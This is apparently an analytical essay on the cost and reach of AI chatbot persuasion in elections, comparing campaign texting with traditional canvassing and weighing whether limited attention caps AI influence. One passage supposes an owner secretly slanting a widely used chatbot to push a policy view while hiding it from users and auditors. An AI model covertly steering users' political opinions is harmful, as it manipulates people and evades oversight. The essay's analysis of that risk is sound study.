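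where c is the cost of each text, including the conversations that follow, r is the share of texts that lead to a conversation, and e is the share of conversations that change a vote. The table applies this to Vector's response rate under three assumptions, of which the last is simply a low value for comparison.

| Assumed share of conversations that change a vote | Voters gained from 3 million texts | Cost per text at which each voter gained costs $100 |
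|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1,400 | 4.7 cents |
| 1.3% | about 470 | 1.6 cents |
| 0.5% | 175 | 0.6 cents |

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots with standard campaign methods, using two survey experiments and a simulation of a real campaign. It accounts for both steps that persuasion requires, since a voter has to receive a message and then accept it. As Simon reports, the paper estimates that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with the $100 for traditional campaigning shown in the last column.

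With $1 million, a campaign would then persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people using chatbots, compared with 10,000 without them. This saving is useful but much smaller than one would expect from the price of running a model, because reaching voters still costs money. With Vector's response rate and a 4% effect, each text would have to cost between 2.2 and 3.5 cents to match the estimate by Chen and colleagues. If fewer conversations changed a vote, the texts would have to cost even less.

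The estimated cost per persuaded voter for traditional methods also depends on the type of election. In the field experiments that Kalla and Broockman reviewed, campaign contact had no average effect on votes in general elections, so spending more on it would not win votes. If party loyalty also made voters resist chatbots, the chatbots' cost per persuaded voter would rise too.

### Limited attention or unnoticed influence?

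Simon and Tadepalli believe that attention will limit AI persuasion. Simon thinks getting someone to listen is harder than persuading them once they do. Tadepalli says that people who volunteer for an experiment may not hold their views strongly and tend to trust the model they talk to. There is no reason to expect either of a voter who gets a text from a campaign. Much of the evidence fits this view: few voters answered the texts, accounts in the known foreign operations mostly talked to each other, and an open conversation worked in Kalla's experiment while eight weeks of covert argument had little or no effect.

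Tadepalli also argues that if AI persuasion were powerful, it would have shown up in the midterms. This part of his case is weaker, because nobody measured how many votes AI changed. The firms counted texts and replies, the Wesleyan Media Project counted advertisements and money, and the Princeton team rated ChatGPT's answers. A campaign would have to run a randomised experiment with its chatbot to measure how many votes the chatbot changed.

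The alternative view is that AI influences people mainly through tools they already use, such as a writing assistant or a chatbot that helps with work. These tools don't have to compete for attention. The analysts mostly didn't mention their influence, which could be small for each person and still matter if one company's model reaches enough people. Suppose 20 million voters used the same chatbot and its owner secretly made it argue for one side of a policy. If this moved support by the 1 percentage point that Kalla found, 200,000 people would change their answer. By comparison, Vector's 3 million texts moved 1,400 people on the most favourable assumption in the table.

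That calculation makes covert influence look more dangerous than the evidence supports. The 1-point effect may be zero, and it measures people's opinion on a policy, not how they vote. Kalla's chatbot also argued against whatever view each person held instead of pushing everyone the same way. The owner would also have to keep the slant secret from 20 million users and from researchers who run audits like Princeton's.

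The two views differ on which people are at risk. If attention is the main limit, a campaign's chatbot will influence few voters, and companies that already have people's attention will have the most opportunity to persuade. Kalla's result suggests that even these companies would gain little by arguing covertly against opinions people already hold. It is less informative about cases where people have no opinion yet and ask the model for help. In such cases, the analysts followed a coin toss 86% of the time.
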